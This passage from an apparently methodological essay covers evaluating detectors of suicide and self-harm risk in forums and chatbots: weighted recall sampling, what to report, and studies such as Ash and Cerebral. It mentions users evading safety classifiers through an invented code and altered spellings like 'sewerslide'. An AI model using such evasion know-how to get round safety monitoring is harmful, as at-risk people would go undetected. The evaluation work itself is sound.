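| All lower scores | 978,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 326 | 0 |

The estimated recall is now 600/780, or 0.77. If the low-scoring posts contain no events, the 95% interval narrows to 0.68–0.85.

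The weights in the fifth column are essential. An event that had a probability *q* of being selected for labelling counts as 1/*q* events. If the team ignored the weights and treated the 5,000 labels as a simple random sample, 18 events would suggest about 3,600 missed events and a recall of 0.14. Every unflagged post also needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a group that nobody sampled.

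The narrower interval depends on an assumption about the low-scoring posts. After 3,000 labels without an event, the group's unlabelled posts could still contain about 980 events, which would lower recall to 0.34. Ruling out more than 100 events would take about 29,000 labels. Some events get very low scores. One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm, and the safety classifier missed messages that used only the code. A second source, such as reports from other users or a different kind of detector, can help the team find such posts.

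Several groups have studied how to choose the test sample. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, consider a European law that requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation. They argue that platforms should report precision and recall. They also show in simulations that grouping items by classifier score and sampling from each group makes it practical to estimate recall without bias.

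Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine bands with unequal chances of selection inside each band. They used this method to estimate how often classifiers make errors, which are another kind of rare event. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, its mean squared error was about one-ninth that of random sampling. On a small breast-cancer dataset, unequal chances without bands did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted the errors poorly, but adding bands made the results better than random sampling. On another set of digits, unequal chances worked better without bands. The forum's team should therefore try its sampling plan on the tuning data first.

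### What to report

Readers need the following results to judge the test, each for a different reason.

- **The four counts** of true and false positives and negatives, for posts and for episodes. Readers can compute any score from them and check what a percentage refers to. Swaminathan and colleagues report that their system correctly passed over 97% of ordinary messages. With an event rate of 0.55%, that would imply a precision of about 15%, but they report 66%. The 97% evidently covers only messages that had already passed a word filter, and over all messages the figure is above 99%.
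- **Precision and recall on events**, with intervals that come from resampling whole users. F1 alone can be the same for detectors that make opposite errors.
- **A constant classifier and a simple baseline**, such as a word list. In 171,468 entries by 22 teenagers, 749 of them about suicide, Bloom and colleagues' word list had an F1 of 0.68 and GPT-4o mini, prompted with a few examples, had 0.51. Both found 86% of the events, but the model raised more false alarms. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so a current one might well do better, but only a comparison would show it.
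- **A small model fine-tuned on the same labels.** On TalkLife, the small network that Tsakalidis and colleagues trained beat every language model that Ali and colleagues tested. A small model is also cheaper to run, and the posts need not leave the forum's own machines.
- **Results for several draws and orders of the prompt examples.** Their spread shows how much of a score is due to one lucky prompt. The team should use tuning data to choose the prompt for the final system, and a crossed experiment can separate the effect of the number of examples from that of their label mix.
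- **Unreadable answers**, counted separately for events and ordinary posts. In use, an answer that the program cannot read raises no alarm, so on an event it is a miss.
- **Precision at the expected event rate**, whenever the test set contains extra events. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* reports a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83 on 104 crisis messages and 74 others. Only two of the 74 raised a false alarm, but at an event rate of 0.1% the same error rates would give a precision of about 3%. With so few ordinary messages, the interval for the false-positive rate alone would allow anything from 1% to 10%.

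### A study of risky chatbot behaviour

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues followed parts of this plan in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (November 2026). They built detectors for eight kinds of chatbot behaviour that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as better than human company. The detectors look for these events in the chatbot's replies and do not judge whether a user is at risk.

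The researchers generated 47,062 replies in staged conversations and used a language model to label each reply for all eight behaviours. About 2.7% of these labels were positive. One person then labelled 644 of the replies, and the researchers kept 30% of those for the final test. Their best system was a cascade, in which a simple classifier selects likely cases and a language model confirms or rejects them. Its precision was 0.86, its recall 0.76 and its F1 0.79, averaged over the eight behaviours.

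Akpinar and colleagues kept replies to related test questions on the same side of each split and chose the thresholds using separate data. Because they averaged scores only over the behaviours to be detected, a detector that never flagged anything would have scored zero. But they had only one annotator, so they could not measure how much people agree on the labels. They also chose the 644 replies to include more positives, so the precision of 0.86 does not apply to ordinary conversations.

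They checked the cascade's alarms by hand on conversations from outside sources. Its precision was 97% on a small public set of chats linked to delusions and about 76% on excerpts from a companion chatbot. They acknowledge that they could not estimate recall because they did not label a representative sample of the unflagged replies. Two-part sampling would have let them estimate it, though with a wide margin of error for rare behaviours.

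On WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations, the cascade flagged 1.5% of replies, while the language-model judge on its own flagged 0.4%. This is hard to explain, because the cascade raises an alarm only when the judge agrees, so it should not flag more replies than the judge. Random variation between the judge's runs could explain a small excess, but probably not one this large. Reporting the four counts for each stage would help readers find the cause.

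#### Detections that cluster

Akpinar and colleagues also applied the cascade to 6,237 replies from 705 conversations with users who showed signs of delusion. After a reply that reinforced the user's attachment to the chatbot, the next reply was 7.3 times as likely to do so as the average reply. Claims of emotion had the lowest reported factor, 3.6. The behaviours also tended to occur in the same reply.

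Part of this pattern may reflect differences between conversations. If a behaviour occurred in only one conversation in five, and at random within those, a detection in one reply would still make a detection in the next reply five times as likely as average. Nobody checked all these alarms, so clustered detector errors could also contribute. Whatever the cause, the replies contain less information than 6,237 independent ones, so researchers should sample and resample whole conversations.

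Encouraging users to violate someone's privacy is one of the eight behaviours, but the clustering analysis sensibly leaves it out because the cascade detected too few cases for a stable estimate. The count may be low because chatbots rarely did this in these conversations or because the cascade missed cases. The only way to tell is to label replies that the cascade didn't flag.

Rare behaviours also make the average scores less certain. If a behaviour had only five positives in the final test, missing one more of them would lower its recall by 20 points and the average recall by 2.5 points. For comparison, the cascade led the language-model judge by 2 points in average F1.

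### Detectors in use

Swaminathan and colleagues' October 2022 test is one of the few with results from a working service. Patients sent 102,471 messages that month, and 0.55% of them were crises. A filter of 275 words and phrases selected about a tenth of the messages, and a simple statistical model scored those. Crisis staff saw the alarms in their chat program and marked each one as right or wrong. The reported recall was 0.975 and the reported precision was 0.66, which corresponds to about 26 alarms a day.

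The earlier test was misleading. A third of its messages were crises, and the system wrongly flagged 88% of the ordinary ones. Among the October messages that passed the filter, 5.4% were crises, so at that rate the precision formula would have predicted about 6% precision. The actual precision was eleven times as high. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that the first test was harder because it included ordinary messages from patients approaching a crisis. But these made up only about 29% of the labelled ordinary messages, so they can explain only part of the difference. By October, the team had also retrained the model on all its labelled data.

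The recall of 0.975 is less certain than its narrow published interval suggests. Staff labelled only the alarms, and the researchers assumed every other message was ordinary unless someone reported it as a crisis, so crises that nobody noticed count as true negatives. If staff had also labelled a random sample of 5,000 unflagged messages and found no crises, the result would have supported a recall of at least about 0.90. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of the crisis messages that the filter blocked, with four in the text and 28 in a table. If the table is right, recall was at most 0.95.

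Stamatis and colleagues drew such a sample for Ash. Clinicians labelled 600 random conversations without knowing the automated systems' decisions, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The language-model judge had flagged all six and five others, so its recall was 6/6, with a confidence interval of 54% to 100%, and its precision was 6/11.

Ash had offered crisis resources in all six conversations. From this, Stamatis and colleagues conclude that it fails to do so in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations contained an event, so Ash could fail in half of those and still be within that limit. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash, and the conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data.

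Ash also has a separate safety classifier, which triggers a banner with crisis resources. In the wider audit of 20,000 conversations, the judge and the classifier flagged the same 456 conversations, and clinicians confirmed 80 that only the judge had flagged. Even if all 456 were real, the classifier caught at most 85% of the events that the judge found. In 77 of the 80 missed cases, Ash itself offered crisis resources.

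There is much less evidence on general chatbots. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review from August 2026, calls research on real-time detection in deployed consumer chatbots "virtually nonexistent".

### Whether alarms help anyone

A detector can pass every test described so far without helping any users, because the benefit depends on what people do after an alarm. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, October 2026) reports on research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources.

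The best evidence of benefit so far concerns speed. At Cerebral, the median time for staff to review a crisis message was 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day, compared with an average of over nine hours before the system was introduced. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* reports a similar change on a peer-support forum, where the median time to answer a crisis message fell from 2 hours 23 minutes to 47 minutes after launch, and to 29 minutes after moderators were trained.

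Both studies compared before and after, so other changes could have contributed. On the forum, the reply time for the least urgent messages also fell at launch, from 38 minutes to 22, which suggests that moderators may simply have had more time. Neither study measured whether patients or users were better off.

A trial would have to compare similar people with and without alarms. The forum could randomly choose which users' alarms reach the moderators and leave the other users to ordinary moderation. Many moderators would object to withholding warnings that already exist. It would be fairer to introduce the detector in different parts of the forum on randomly chosen dates, so that everyone gets it eventually and the parts still waiting serve as the comparison.

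*Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention*, another review from August 2026, proposes judging these systems by how quickly staff review alerts, whether the response is proportionate, and whether young people get a safety plan and reach care. A trial should also measure later suicidal thoughts and attempts, and harms such as distress from false alarms and slower replies to everyone else. It should compare all users assigned to each group, including those the detector missed or moderators never reached.

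Such a trial would be large. Suppose that 10% of flagged users have a crisis within a month and that alarms reduce this to 8%. The trial would need about 3,200 flagged users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or more if the forum introduces the detector part by part. If the forum's 2,000 monthly alarms concerned 1,000 different users, enrollment would take more than six months.

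The outcomes should come from interviews or health records, because people who know that software is reading their posts may write differently. Bloom and colleagues note that teenagers already use altered spellings such as "sewerslide" to avoid detection. If the detector measured the outcome, a change in spelling would look like an improvement in health. Interviews also have a weakness, because participants drop out of long studies, as Mitchell and colleagues warn. Those in crisis may be the most likely to drop out.
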